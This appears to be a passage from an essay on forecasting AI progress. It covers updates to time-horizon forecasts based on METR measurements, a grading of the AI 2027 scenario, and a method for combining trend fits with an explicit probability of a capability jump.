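In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Her median was only slightly above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software were much too conservative, and she raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

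In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. On a smooth curve fitted to the percentiles in Cotra's January forecast, 27 hours falls at about the 58th percentile. Judged by the published figure, the January forecast was far more accurate than the one she replaced it with.

A noisy reading should move an estimate only part of the way. If s is the forecaster's uncertainty beforehand and r is the uncertainty of the reading, both as standard deviations in doublings, then:

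weight on the reading = s² / (s² + r²)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. With a doubling every 131 days, a forecaster would have expected about 7.5 hours for the new model. Suppose her uncertainty was half a doubling. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies an r of about 0.93 doublings. She would therefore give METR's estimate a weight of 22% and raise her own from 7.5 hours to 8.3. After ten more months at the same pace, her forecast would be about 42 hours, compared with 60 if she had started from METR's 12.

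Cotra had other reasons to raise her forecast, and she didn't take the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

The change of tasks makes it harder to say who was right. Growth from 5 hours to 27 in a year is one doubling every five months, but METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months on the new tasks. This may be because the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, so older models would have shorter horizons on them. If Opus 4.5's 5 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 50 hours on the old tasks by November. By this rough conversion, Cotra's January median was one doubling too low and her March guess was one doubling too high.

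Updating on the growth rate is safer than updating on one model's level, which is more sensitive to errors in the human task times, as ErnestScribbler showed. But even the growth rate depends on the tasks. The AI Futures Project cut its median doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in early 2026, partly because METR's revised suite showed a faster trend than the old one. METR would have to run enough of the same models on both suites to separate a change in the models from a change in the test. Anyone writing a forecasting question could also specify in advance which suite counts.

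In January, Cotra made ten other predictions that didn't depend on METR's tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of achieving each of five milestones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August, she estimated in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Models had finished a Pokémon game and got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, but none was known to have organised a wedding. By a generous count, AI had achieved four of the ten, while her probabilities implied five by the end of December. This count fits her estimate, but it also fits progress only slightly faster than she had forecast.

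### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its predicted pace. Their headline figure for 2025 was 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 newer data had raised it to about 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

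The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

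In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If the other metrics had advanced at 75% of the predicted pace over the 19 months since publication, they would be about five months behind schedule, and about ten months behind the research speedup. Such a gap is possible because benchmark scores and company valuations can lag while AI becomes more useful to researchers.

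Readers can check the 2025 grades against a public spreadsheet, although the scenario's own authors did the grading. The five-month lead comes from one company, and METR could not publish most of the evidence behind it. If the overall acceleration was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, much or all of the lead would disappear. In February, AI's contribution to research was still behind the scenario's schedule. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred on most of its measures, but it was much closer than the large surveys.

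### Why the record can't settle much

Forecasts can be scored against only a few outcomes, and those outcomes are correlated. Both results in Steinhardt's second contest came from GPT-4, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have missed twice. Jumps are even rarer. Suppose one forecaster gives a five-month jump a 30% chance each year and another gives it 5%. If the first is right, it would take about nine years, on average, for the results to favour her forecast by 20 to 1.

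People also choose which forecasts to publish and grade. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest predictions, and a prediction can be loud partly because it is bold. A forecaster who did badly may never write about it. Todd and Cotra are useful partly because they listed their misses, but their readers still can't tell how many others made similar forecasts and kept quiet.

Forecasters can do well on many scored questions by assuming that things will stay much as they are. *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from ForecastBench, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average, or whether expected inflation will have risen a year from now. Alexander argues that AI forecasters' success on conventional questions does not show how well they would do on unusual ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run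 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about catastrophic risk by 2100. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 will be accurate.

### What happens to each forecast after a jump

Trend fits usually react too little to a jump. Suppose the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 were evenly spaced in time, and the next one scored 5.8 points above their trend line. Refitting the line to all 14 would raise its prediction for the following model by only 1.7 points. If the jump was permanent, that prediction would still be 4.1 points too low, or about three and a half months behind. Shifting the whole line up by 5.8 points would close that gap, but it would make later predictions too high if the score was a fluke.

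Simulation runs that match a surprising result usually have other extreme inputs, so a model can overreact if the modellers keep only those runs, as they did with the AI Futures Model in November. A survey of dates doesn't change until someone repeats it. Panels can respond within weeks if the organisers ask the right question. Scenario writers have to rewrite the path from the jump onwards.

| Method | Inputs | Treatment of a jump | Record | Suitable horizon |
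|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Counts of past cases | Gives its probability, but no cause or date | Too few jumps to score | One year to a decade |
| Trend fits | Past scores and release dates | Leave it out, then adjust slowly | Matched or beat people in the 2022 tournament; long-run trends were too slow after 2024 | Months to two years |
| Simulation models | Compute, research effort, guesses about AI's contribution | Allow steep growth but no sudden step | Too slow on AI's effect on research in 2026 | One to ten years, for comparing assumptions |
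| Large surveys | Many researchers' opinions | Hide it inside a date | Decades too late on mathematics | Long-run opinion, not dates |
| Expert panels | Repeated forecasts with reasons | Can ask for its probability directly | Medians beat individuals; superforecasters were too slow on AI | Up to about two years |
| Scenarios | Trends and the authors' judgement | Can include one, on a single path | *AI 2027* too fast on most 2025 metrics, later too slow on AI's effect on research | One to three years, for planning |

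### Combining the methods

The simplest combination is a trend with an explicit chance of a break. If b is the probability of a break before the deadline:

P(event) = (1 − b) × P(event without a break) + b × P(event with a break)

Take the chance that a public model reaches a time horizon of one work-month, 167 hours, by May 2027. Starting from 27 hours in November and doubling every 3.6 months, the trend reaches only 86 hours by then. If horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the chance of a work-month is 5.5%. A jump worth five months of progress would add 1.4 doublings and raise the chance to 76%. A yearly jump probability of 30% is about 16% over six months, so:

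0.84 × 5.5% + 0.16 × 76% ≈ 17%

Adding the break triples the chance of an early arrival. Each term can come from a different method. Base rates give a starting value for b, which a panel that includes company staff can adjust. A simulation model can estimate how fast progress would be after a break that sped up research, and a scenario can describe what people would have to do in response.

The same approach improves the numerical forecast from the start of this section. Suppose a third forecaster gives 70% weight to the narrow forecast and 30% to a jump whose size is centred on 5.8 points with a standard deviation of 5.

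| Result | Narrow | Wide | Trend plus a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the trend line | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Five months ahead | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| A year ahead | 26.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

If five-month jumps happen in 30% of years and the other years follow the trend, the third forecaster averages 2.4 and the other two about 2.9. Widening the whole forecast also protects against a jump, but it wastes probability on results that neither a steady trend nor a jump would produce.

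Todd made a related mistake in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last or the old one would return, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. On the ECI, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one was 14. A forecast of 10 points matches neither, so an undecided forecaster should give half the probability to each trend. A break can also be a slowdown, which *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027, and a slowdown needs its own scenario and probability.

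A forecaster can avoid counting the arrival of reasoning models twice by fitting the trend line only to the steady period since they arrived and including the jump in the base rate. Averaging several methods helps less when they all depend on METR's tasks.
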